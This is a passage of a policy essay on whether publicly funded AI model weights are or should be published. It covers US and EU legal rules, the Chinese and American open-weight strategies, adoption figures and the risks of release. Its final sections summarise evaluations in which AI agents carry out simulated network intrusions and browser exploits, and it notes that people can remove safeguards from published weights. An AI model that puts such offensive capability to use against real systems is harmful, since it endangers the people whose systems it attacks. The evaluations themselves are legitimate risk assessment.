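Federal employees are also unlikely to train a frontier model by themselves, and section 105 does not automatically cover contractors or universities. According to the House report on the bill, reproduced by Justia, each agency could decide case by case whether a contractor or grantee may hold copyright in work done with government funds. Section 105 also lets the government receive copyrights from others. The government could therefore own copyright in a contractor's model that it could not have claimed if its own staff had trained it.

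The US Department of Energy's *Rights in data-technology transfer* (2024), the standard contract for companies that run its national laboratories, shows how an agency uses this freedom. A contractor that plans to sell software or technical data, normally within five years, can ask for permission to claim copyright in them. The government may still copy and adapt the material, but it gains the right to distribute copies to the public only when the contractor stops selling or an agreed period runs out, so taxpayers may have to wait until then for access.

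American courts have gone further with the law, holding that nobody can own it. The Supreme Court applied that principle when Georgia tried to enforce copyright in its annotated legal code. People need to be able to read the rules that bind them. Model weights don't bind anyone, so campaigners can't simply apply the same principle to them, though they would have a stronger argument for a model that decided benefit claims than for a chatbot.

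### Inventions made with federal money

Patent law favours the developer more explicitly. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, non-profits and small businesses keep ownership of inventions they make with federal funds. The government gets a free licence to use each invention and, in limited circumstances, can require the owner to license it to others (known as "march-in rights").

Even aggressive use of that power would not produce a set of weights. A patent might cover a new training method, which it must describe publicly. A rival with a licence could use the method but would still have to buy the chips and train its own model. The Act matters here mostly as a sign that Congress wanted federal research to lead to products on the market. Congress took the same view of joint projects with companies. According to the statute reproduced by CustomsMobile, for five years from October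 2000 officials could waive the government's own licence at nuclear-security laboratories if keeping it would substantially inhibit the commercialisation of an important invention.

An agency that wants openness can write it into a grant. The energy department's award rules, as FindLaw sets them out, allow for cases where the department specifies open-source treatment of software. The same rules also mention statutes that protect research data, typically for up to five years, so a programme's purpose can favour either openness or protection.

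### Federal rules on sharing code

Two newer American rules come closer to "public money, public code", and one of them mentions weights. The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025) requires agencies to share their custom-developed code, "including models and model weights", across the federal government for AI applications in active use. Where practicable, agencies must also release "AI code" to the public as open source.

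The part of that instruction about public release does not mention weights. A campaigner could argue that it covers them because the memorandum has just defined code to include them. But the sentence between the definition and the instruction lists "AI code, models, and data" separately, which suggests that "AI code" alone excludes models. That reading seems more natural to me than one that creates a duty to publish every model.

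Either reading leaves wide exceptions. An agency need not share anything if a law or contract forbids it, or if sharing would create an identifiable risk to national security, privacy, public safety or the agency's work. The memorandum does not apply to AI inside national security systems or to most research. Its definition of "agency" also leaves out government-owned laboratories run by contractors, where a federal frontier model might well be trained. Citizens cannot enforce the memorandum, which, according to a footnote, "does not create rights or obligations for the public".

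The other rule is a statute, Congress's *Source Code Harmonization and Reuse in Information Technology Act* (2024), or SHARE IT Act. Agencies must store their custom-developed code where federal employees can reach it, and must obtain enough rights from contractors to let other agencies use and modify it. The Act defines source code as commands written in a programming language, so the definition doesn't cover weights. But the Act also extends to "artifacts" needed to deploy the code, and a lawyer could argue that weights qualify because a language model's software is useless without them.

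Winning that argument would help other agencies more than it would help citizens, because both rules aim to stop agencies paying twice for the same thing, and sharing within government is enough for that. Agencies decide whether to use a public or private repository, according to JD Supra's *SHARE IT Act Requires Agencies to Share Custom-Developed Source Code*. Classified code is exempt, as is code for national security systems or from intelligence agencies. The public does get the metadata, including contract numbers, so a citizen may be able to find out that a project exists and who worked on it.

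### A work, software or a record

These rules all depend on categories that lawmakers wrote before anyone had to classify a file of several hundred billion numbers.

Copyright protects works with a human author. People choose a model's training data and settings, but an automatic process sets the weights, so it is unsettled whether the weights count as anyone's work. If they do not, a developer has to rely on secrecy and contracts to control them. The absence of copyright does not oblige anyone to publish the weights, so it would help campaigners less than they might hope.

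It is just as doubtful that weights count as software. In its laboratory contracts, the Department of Energy defines software as instructions that make a computer perform operations, together with material that enables someone to produce the program. It defines a computer database separately, as a collection of data that a computer can store, process and operate on. Weights arguably fit the second definition better, since a program reads them and uses them in its calculations. This matters because the contract's procedure for releasing software as open source is simpler than its procedure for claiming copyright in other data.

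A citizen's claim to a copy depends mainly on whether the weights count as a "record". The Freedom of Information Act gives people access to agency records in any format, including electronic ones. But in *SDC Development Corp. v. Mathews* (1976), a federal appeals court refused a company's request for the National Library of Medicine's computerised index of medical articles. The court reasoned that Congress had wanted to expose how agencies work, and that the index was reference material. A federal court in California took a similar approach in *Gilmore v. Department of Energy* (1998), which concerned video-conferencing software from Sandia National Laboratories. Weights are more like that software than like a memo. A requester would have a better argument if the agency used the model to make decisions, because the weights would then be part of how the agency works.

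### A request to a national laboratory

Suppose a contractor runs a national laboratory for the Department of Energy. The laboratory and a private AI company train a language model on the laboratory's supercomputer under a cooperative research and development agreement, starting from one of the company's unpublished models. The finished weights stay on the laboratory's machines, and a citizen asks the department for a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The request would have to overcome five obstacles.

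1. **Describing the file.** The citizen must describe the record well enough for staff to find it. The model's name and version should do, so the request succeeds here.

2. **Showing that it is a record.** The department could cite the Sandia case and refuse. The citizen could reply that the law covers electronic information and that the department uses the model. The outcome is uncertain.

3. **Ownership.** Under the standard contract, the government owns technical data and software that the laboratory first produces in its work. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2024) includes the same clause. A separate clause makes most other laboratory records government property, with exceptions such as confidential financial information. The new weights would probably pass, although the agreement with the company could set different terms for what they produce together. The company's original model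 would remain its own.

4. **Possession.** Under its disclosure rule, the Department of Energy (2022) releases government-owned records even when a contractor holds them. It makes an exception for technical data if the contractor certifies that disclosure would harm their commercial value. People can obtain such data only once the government itself has them. Here the weights are on machines that the contractor runs, so a certificate would probably stop the request. The department has a contractual right to demand a copy, but the rule does not oblige it to do so for a requester.

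5. **Exemptions.** If the department does hold a copy, it can still withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person, as well as anything another statute protects. The *Statutory Appendix* to a Supreme Court filing reprints both exemptions. The law on cooperative research lets an agency protect commercially valuable results for up to five years. This is where the request most clearly fails.

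An agency could not black out the company's part of these weights and release the rest, as agencies often do with partly secret documents. Training started from the company's model and adjusted its numbers, so the company's contribution is spread throughout the file. A citizen might still get test results or safety reports, and the department's rule favours disclosure of records about public health and safety.

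If the laboratory had trained the model alone, from scratch, and had sent the department a copy, the third and fourth obstacles would largely disappear and the commercial exemption would be harder to use. An unclassified model behind the frontier might then be released, if a court accepted it as a record. A frontier model would still face security objections unrelated to the company.

Publishing is much easier if the laboratory wants to publish. If the weights are treated as software, the contractor notifies the part of the department that paid for the work. If officials neither agree nor object within two weeks, the contractor can publish. In this example it would also need the company's consent, unless their agreement already gave it. The law therefore leaves the decision mainly to the people who made the model and those who funded it.

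### European rules

European law has similar gaps. The EU's Open Data Directive of 2019 governs the reuse of public-sector documents that people can already obtain, but creates no new right to obtain them. According to its preamble, "document" is not meant to include computer programs, although member states can choose to cover them. A campaigner would therefore want weights to count as data under EU law, whereas under US law it would help if they counted as code. The directive also requires member states to support open access to publicly funded research data on the principle of "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", which leaves room to withhold a dangerous model.

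EU citizens and residents can request documents from EU institutions under a 2001 regulation. For EUROPA, the large model that the European Commission is supporting with computing time, Domyn and its partners would normally hold the weights, and the Commission might not have a copy to release. The regulation also has exceptions for public security and commercial interests. An overriding public interest can outweigh the commercial exception, as the EU's highest court found in 2024 in a case about access to technical standards for toys. However, those standards formed part of EU law, which makes the case similar to the Georgia one and different from a request for weights.

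The Interoperable Europe Act of 2024 requires public bodies to share certain software with one another on request. Like the American rules, it mainly serves other officials. Some national laws go further. Italy requires public administrations to publish the source code of software made to their specifications, and Switzerland has required the same of its federal authorities since 2024, though both make exceptions for security. These laws come close to what FSFE wants, but they were written for source code and may not apply at all to a university consortium or a private company that trains a model with public money. In Europe too, grant conditions are more likely than a citizen's request to get the weights released.

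### What voters have asked for

A legislature could close these gaps by including weights in a funding law, and strong public demand might persuade it to do so, but there is little evidence of such demand. FSFE's 39,366 signatures equal less than 0.01% of the EU's population of about 450 million, and they were for a petition about software rather than weights. A petition also counts only committed supporters, so it doesn't measure what everyone else thinks.

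*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll from that month's American elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. It gives neither the exact question nor the sample size. The result doesn't show what voters think about model weights, and it combines two subjects, so a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills would count alongside one afraid of losing a job to AI.

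Democrats, who took both houses of Congress, have more specific plans. Lau and colleagues report that they have promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports, data centres and government surveillance. Democrats and outside groups also want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

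These are all demands for oversight. Congress could meet them by giving inspectors access to a model and publishing their findings, without letting anyone download the weights. A power to halt risky deployments could even block the release of weights. Some supporters of oversight may also want open weights, since independent researchers can test a published model without asking its owner, but the proposals that Lau and colleagues describe do not require them.

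Support for public ownership would not settle the question either. Some people may want the state to own AI so that citizens share the profits, as South Korea's ministry intends, and they would have a reason to keep the weights closed. Others may want everyone to be able to use the model for free, and a free service would satisfy many of them without the weights being published.

Pollsters could separate these views by asking whether anyone in the world should be able to download and alter the model, once about a model similar to those already available and once about the most capable one in existence. If they asked only whether publicly funded AI should be available to the public, someone who wanted a free chatbot and someone who wanted the weights would both answer yes.

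Public demand also played little visible part in the releases so far, which researchers and funders brought about. Researchers and start-ups that need the weights will probably keep pressing funders for openness, and they may not need much help from voters to get an ordinary national model released. With a frontier model, they would be asking officials to publish it when voters and legislators want tighter control of the most capable systems.

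## Why governments fund open models on purpose

Even if voters don't ask for it, a government that trails in AI, or that wants other countries to use its technology, may gain more from publishing a model than from keeping it private. Chinese officials have encouraged open models for years, partly for this reason, and American officials now cite the results when they argue for funding open models at home. This is a good reason to publish a model that roughly matches what people can already download, but a much weaker reason to publish one at the frontier.

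### What a state gains by giving weights away

Published weights make a model cheap to use. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer the model to customers, so hosts compete and push the price towards the cost of computing. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, compares two models that scored the same on the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 $4.81.

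Wide use can turn a model into a standard, because developers write tools for systems they already know. The most advanced product does not always become the standard, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*, which gives the example of Android, the phone software that Google publishes openly while earning money from related services. A model also reflects its developer's choices about what it will discuss. Luong notes that Chinese models may censor topics to comply with domestic rules, so a government might also have political reasons to want its own country's models used abroad.

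A popular open model does not lock in its users, though. Singapore's Oversea-Chinese Banking, one of Southeast Asia's biggest banks, has built about 30 internal tools on open models, including DeepSeek, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. It prefers models that many developers know, which favours those that are already popular, but it watches new releases and can switch when it likes one better.

Outside developers also improve the models they download. Luong describes how Chinese laboratories refine one another's models without repeating the expensive first stage of training, while smaller firms adapt them to specialised tasks. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had made from one of Alibaba's. This sharing helps a country short of advanced chips because it saves computing power that several companies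 would otherwise use on the same work.

Luong sees data as a further benefit. A factory that uses a cheap open model to inspect its products collects images and measurements that can improve the next model. Those data belong to the factory, not to the model's developer. China gains if its own manufacturers share what they collect, but it gets no such data from a foreign user such as a bank in Singapore.

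The remaining motive is independence from foreign suppliers. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Hindustan Times that China was fostering open-source projects as a fallback in case the United States cut off access to its technology. Open weights suit this purpose, and appeal to other countries too, because nobody can withdraw copies already in use. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by Japan's government and the country's largest model when it appeared in March 2026, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's SEA-LION uses Qwen as a base.

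Japan still depends on China for the next version of DeepSeek, and a state that publishes its models gets its influence from this dependence. If the state stopped releasing new models, foreign users would be left with ageing ones and would have to pay to develop them further or move to another supplier.

A government could also win users by subsidising an online service while keeping control of the weights, but this would not offer users the same independence. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that developers in Jakarta or Nairobi are unlikely to commit to a technology that officials elsewhere can turn off. Companies also want to alter models. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it had full flexibility with open models but only limited flexibility with closed ones.

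### State policy and company choice in China

China supported open technology before today's language models existed. Its 2017 national AI plan promoted open-source platforms, and Luong finds the same aim in the 2021 five-year plan, the August 2025 AI+ Initiative and the draft of the next five-year plan. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each invested millions in open-source AI.

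Other Chinese subsidies would help a closed model just as much. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also lists an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups and a national network to pool computing resources. RAND attributes most of the industry's growth to innovation at private companies, which it says the state has made more competitive. It calls some of the state's spending and its allocation of chips wasteful.

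The companies had commercial reasons to publish. Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models until successful open rivals put the company under pressure, and Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. A start-up can use a popular free model to attract engineers, investors and customers. MiniMax, a Shanghai laboratory that had published its models, raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes several ways such companies are trying to make money from the adoption of their free models, but calls the long-term prospects uncertain.

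Observers disagree about how much of this Beijing planned. Two committees of the US House of Representatives concluded in November 2026 that open-weight distribution was a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Eight months earlier, Luong, writing for another congressional body, did not settle whether China had chosen openness or adapted to a shortage of chips. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* describes the split between mostly closed American models and mostly open Chinese ones as "not necessarily by geopolitical design".

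The record best fits a mixture of commercial and state motives. Companies found that publishing their models helped them catch up, and officials encouraged a practice that served national aims. A company that publishes to win customers may stop when it can charge for its best model. The Chinese government would then have to pay companies to publish, order them to do so, or accept that their best models will be closed.

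Beijing's support was most visible in July 2026. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai body meant to spread Chinese AI abroad. The next day, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports.

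Other Chinese officials were already adding conditions. The planning ministry tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the national standards body began drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that by 24 July Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that could cover open weights. Draft controls followed in October, but Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

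### What the adoption figures measure

The most widely quoted evidence that the Chinese approach works comes from OpenRouter, an American service that routes developers' requests to the model they choose. In August 2026, 60% of its token requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China used the figure in their joint report of 20 November, summarised in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026).

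Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Chinese models handled close to 60% of all tokens on OpenRouter, almost three times their share in January. That figure covers users everywhere and counts only Chinese models, whereas the committees' similar figure covers American requests and counts open models from any country.

Vercel, another American company whose gateway connects developers to models, recorded an open-weight share of 62% on 22 August and 54% three days later. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, took these figures from the Xinhua news agency. Such a large change in three days is a good reason not to rely on any single day's figure.

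All of these services probably attract developers who compare models and care about price. Their data omit companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the figures could overstate open models' share of the whole market. They also omit companies that run downloaded weights on their own servers, which could make the figures too low. The committees think the understatement could be drastic, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

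Such data can miss heavy use, such as Airbnb's. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the company runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 customer-support cases and calls. DoorDash, the delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each, but neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything.

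Shares of tokens also differ greatly from shares of spending. If open models handle 60% of tokens and closed models cost four times as much per token, as in Luong's comparison, open models receive 60 / (60 + 40 × 4), or about 27%, of the spending. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times more, and at that ratio the open share of spending falls below 5%. Customers may well use cheaper models for bulk routine work and pay more for help with hard problems.

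Figures from Hugging Face come closer to measuring technical influence. According to The Decoder's summary of the Stanford research, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than the 15.8% for Americans. Their lead was far wider among newly adapted models on the site, 63% of which were based on Chinese models in September 2025. Adapting a model takes work, so this is stronger evidence of influence than downloads, though many adapted models may never be used.

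Even companies that rely heavily on Chinese models can replace them. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, a coding company that built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. China has gained many foreign users at low cost, but could lose some of them if politics change.

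### The American response

The White House adopted the argument in its *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July. The plan calls for leading open models "founded on American values" and says they have "geostrategic value" because they could become world standards in research and some kinds of business. It leaves the choice to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and asks the government to make open development easier, chiefly by helping start-ups and academics get computing power.

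A year later the administration had carried out part of that plan. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* found that 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors had supplied resources to the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers access to computing. It found no sign of the promised market in which small developers could buy computing time without long contracts. Government testers had published assessments of several Chinese open models, but the public record did not show whether agencies used those assessments when buying AI.

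In July 2026, companies asked for more government support for open models in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's hosted copy lists more than 250 companies and organisations as signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They want the government to expand access to computing, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend ordinary distillation as a normal way to improve a model, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models.

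The signatories mostly argue from everyday use. They expect organisations to reserve frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and use cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. If so, most of the economic benefit of openness would come from models behind the frontier. For security, however, they want defenders to have models as capable as the attackers'. They acknowledge that a developer loses control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace.

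Congress has one bill devoted to the subject, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced it on 27 August 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152*, 2026), and a House subcommittee passed it five days later. It would direct the Commerce Department to find out what prevents people from using American open models, work with the companies that make them, and publish comparisons with models from foreign adversaries. All the duties listed in the sponsor's summary fall on the department, and none requires a developer to publish anything (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026).

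The subcommittee vote is the bill's latest recorded step. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by the end of the session in early January 2027, and the House has been slow with AI legislation. Eleven other AI bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### The House committees' initiative

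The joint House report of November 2026 goes further than the bill by proposing that the government help build the models. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican committee chairmen who wrote it, began their investigation in April. They found that the United States lacks an open-weight model with the price and performance companies want, and recommended a national initiative to produce one.

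Under the initiative, developers would get public computing power, shared facilities for testing their models, and lawful access to American frontier models for training, which in practice means permission to distil them. Federal agencies would then buy the resulting models or services built on them, giving developers the steady income that releasing weights for free does not bring. The paper also suggests a contest like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

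Permission to distil OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may be the hardest part to arrange, because the companies would be helping competitors imitate their products. Uren expects their lobbyists to be furious. The distilled models would probably be somewhat behind the frontier, since the companies would keep improving their own models in the meantime, but they would be good enough to compete with Kimi or Qwen.

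The recommendation, as Uren quotes it, does not require publication. Its title implies that it will produce open-weight models, but a company could use public computing power to train several models, release one and keep the best for paying customers. A purchasing preference would reward companies for publishing but not require them to. To bind a recipient, an agency would have to specify in the award which model the company must publish, by what date and under what licence. The National Science Foundation's support for Ai2, which exists to produce fully open models, comes much closer to this than any of the newer measures.

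| Measure | What it offers | Status | Duty on developers to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Computing for researchers and start-ups, encouragement to use open models | Partly carried out | None; release left to the developer |
| Industry letter, July 2026 | Requests for computing, shared data and few restrictions | No legal force | None requested |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Commerce Department support and public comparisons | Passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026 | None in the sponsor's summary |
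| House committees' initiative | Public computing, shared testing, lawful distillation, federal purchases | Recommended on 20 November 2026, not enacted | None in the recommendation as quoted |

The initiative is one of twelve recommendations, several of which would restrict Chinese models. The chairmen want to bar these models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak reported in November that Congress had enacted none of the twelve. The chairmen's party then had weeks left in control of the House, so the initiative will probably need Democratic support. It may get some, since Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, told Rogin and Frankel that the United States had to lead in open models as well as closed ones.

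The chairmen argue for urgency by comparing Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. The comparison supports their point about price better than the one about control. Airbnb runs its Chinese models on American servers, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Their report did not establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or a leak at any of the three companies they examined.

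### Who profits from open models

Many signatories of the July letter would make money from the policies they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, whoever trained them. Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models for paying customers, and free weights save them the cost of training what they sell. DoorDash, another signatory, is a large user of them. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, emphasised lower costs when it urged lawmakers in December 2026 to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

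The companies' interest in cheap models does not make their argument wrong. Cheap models help customers as well as hosts, and the companies' own spending decisions are evidence that the savings are real. But their interest does explain why the letter contains no request that they release their most capable models. OpenAI and Google could therefore comfortably sign it while keeping those models closed. The wide support is good evidence that industry wants open models to exist, but weak evidence that it wants frontier models published.

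The letter also contains no figures on how far the benefits would depend on government money. Companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab already publish open models without being paid to. Public funding is easiest to justify where those companies fall short. Uren considers American open models worse than Chinese ones, and the Manhattan Institute complains that releases come one at a time, on no schedule, so developers cannot plan around them. The institute proposes offering laboratories relief from antitrust law in return for regular releases.

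### Whether the motive survives a lead

A state that wants people to adopt its model only has to publish one that is better or cheaper than those they can already download. In December 2026, a model slightly ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been enough. Publishing one as good as the best closed model might have won some extra users, but it would also have given every rival laboratory the rest of the lead that closed models held over open ones. A state seeking adoption therefore has reason to publish a model just ahead of the open competition and withhold anything much better.

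Strong open competition can still push a state to publish models close to its best. To overtake Kimi in early December, the United States would have had to publish a model less than about three months behind its own best. If Chinese laboratories narrowed the gap further, the same policy would require a riskier release each time. If they stopped publishing, the United States could win the open market with a much weaker model.

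China is the closest available test of what happens when a follower catches up, and the evidence so far is mixed. Within a day of its release, Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a front-end coding leaderboard, and reports that Beijing might restrict exports appeared the following week. This suggests that officials value openness less when they have something worth protecting. But security worries could explain the change equally well, and both Xi's public support for openness and Moonshot's November release are evidence against a simple reversal of policy.

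The United States already leads with its closed models, and its officials still want open ones. They regard closed and open models as separate contests, as does Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), which argues that the country needs both. A government that leads at the frontier may therefore still want open models, but only those it can release without giving up its lead, which depends on keeping its best model closed.

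A measured lead doesn't always make officials feel secure, either. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or about to win. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. This anxiety could lead the government to keep funding open models long after the United States had the best ones. But the same officials also want to widen the lead through tighter chip controls and stronger defences against distillation, and publishing a frontier model's weights would undo much of that work.

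## What a government risks by publishing a frontier model

A government that publishes a frontier model takes three risks. Criminals and hostile states can use the model in ways its operator would have blocked. Rivals can catch up without paying for the training. And if the model has a serious flaw, the government cannot correct other people's copies. The first two risks are greater when the government's model is further ahead of the best open one.

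### Marginal risk and the American conclusion of 2024

*Marginal risk* is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If a fraudster can write a convincing email with last year's free model, a new free model that writes the same email adds almost no harm.

At President Biden's request, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration studied the risks of publishing model weights. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from models already published. The risks from a state model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro would rarely meet the last condition.

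NTIA concluded in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence to say either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It had found no model, open or closed, that helped people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more than the internet already did. It called the marginal cyber risk unclear and thought phishing might be the biggest near-term problem. It therefore recommended no immediate restrictions, but said agencies should gather evidence, measure how far open models trailed closed ones, and keep the power to act. In a later export-control rule, quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, the Commerce Department, which includes NTIA, said more definitely that the benefits of open-weight models "currently outweigh the risks".

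NTIA also saw a weakness in its own test. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof of a danger may come only after a dangerous model has been released. Its remedy was to treat the best closed models as an early warning, since open models tend to match them within months or years. For a state with an unpublished frontier model, tests of the best closed models are the best available indication of the capabilities a release would give others.

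### Cyber attacks

The evidence on hacking has changed most since 2024. Researchers at RAND gave novices and people with technical training eight hours to attempt challenges that involved breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. Access to the best chatbots of August 2025 made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands as well as suggest them. The agent, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Its instructions contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the human overseer did little except deal with frozen programs.

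Anthropic can at least monitor Claude Code and ban people who misuse it, but nobody has such control over the open-weight GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. RAND did not run its challenges on GLM-5.2, but this similarity suggests that it could solve many of them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that people on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. A state that published another model at this level would add little to the danger.

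A frontier release would add much more. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compares Kimi K3, the best open-weight model of July 2026, with the leading American closed models. It uses the 32-step simulated network attack described earlier and ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. At the last stage, the attacker can run any program on the target's machine.

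| Measure | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading American models (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
| Flaws on which the model reached the last stage | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The last row is the best available indication of what a frontier release would have added that summer. No downloadable model reached the last stage on any of these flaws, and a release would have let anyone download one that reached it on about half of them. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which makes the comparison more relevant to a release because people can remove the safeguards from published weights. The figures are preliminary, though, and the simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

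Newer tests show a smaller gap. In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals had models attack two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, met about 81% of the goals and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. The gap was larger in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company's network to reach another's. OpenAI's model met 27 of the 31 goals in that scenario and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so a criminal on a fixed budget could make many more attempts with DeepSeek's.

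In another November test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat all five closed models. The Israeli security firm A Security built web applications, each with 14 planted flaws, and ran each model inside the firm's own attack system. DeepSeek found 93% of the flaws in every run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and none came from Anthropic.

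These results are compatible if the gap between open and closed models depends on the task's difficulty. Open models find ordinary flaws in web applications about as well as closed ones, but fall behind on long attacks and on difficult targets such as a browser. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, found the same pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 on multi-step attacks, but Irregular could not verify any successes on its hardest set. The extra harm from a frontier release would therefore come mostly from attacks on well-protected systems.

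Models' ability to carry out such attacks is also growing quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, a model with a six-month lead can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long (2^(6/4.7)). Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol then jumped well above the earlier trend.

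None of these tests measures harm to real people. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against taking this as evidence of safety. That goes slightly too far, because several years without a catastrophe are some evidence about models like those already released, though they are very weak evidence about a model that can do things no published model could do before.

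### Biological and chemical weapons

AI models have also become better at biology and chemistry since 2024. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models beat its baseline of PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended questions, and by up to 90% at helping people work out why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong. Models began writing accurate experimental procedures in late 2024, and AISI reports that these have since proved workable in a laboratory.

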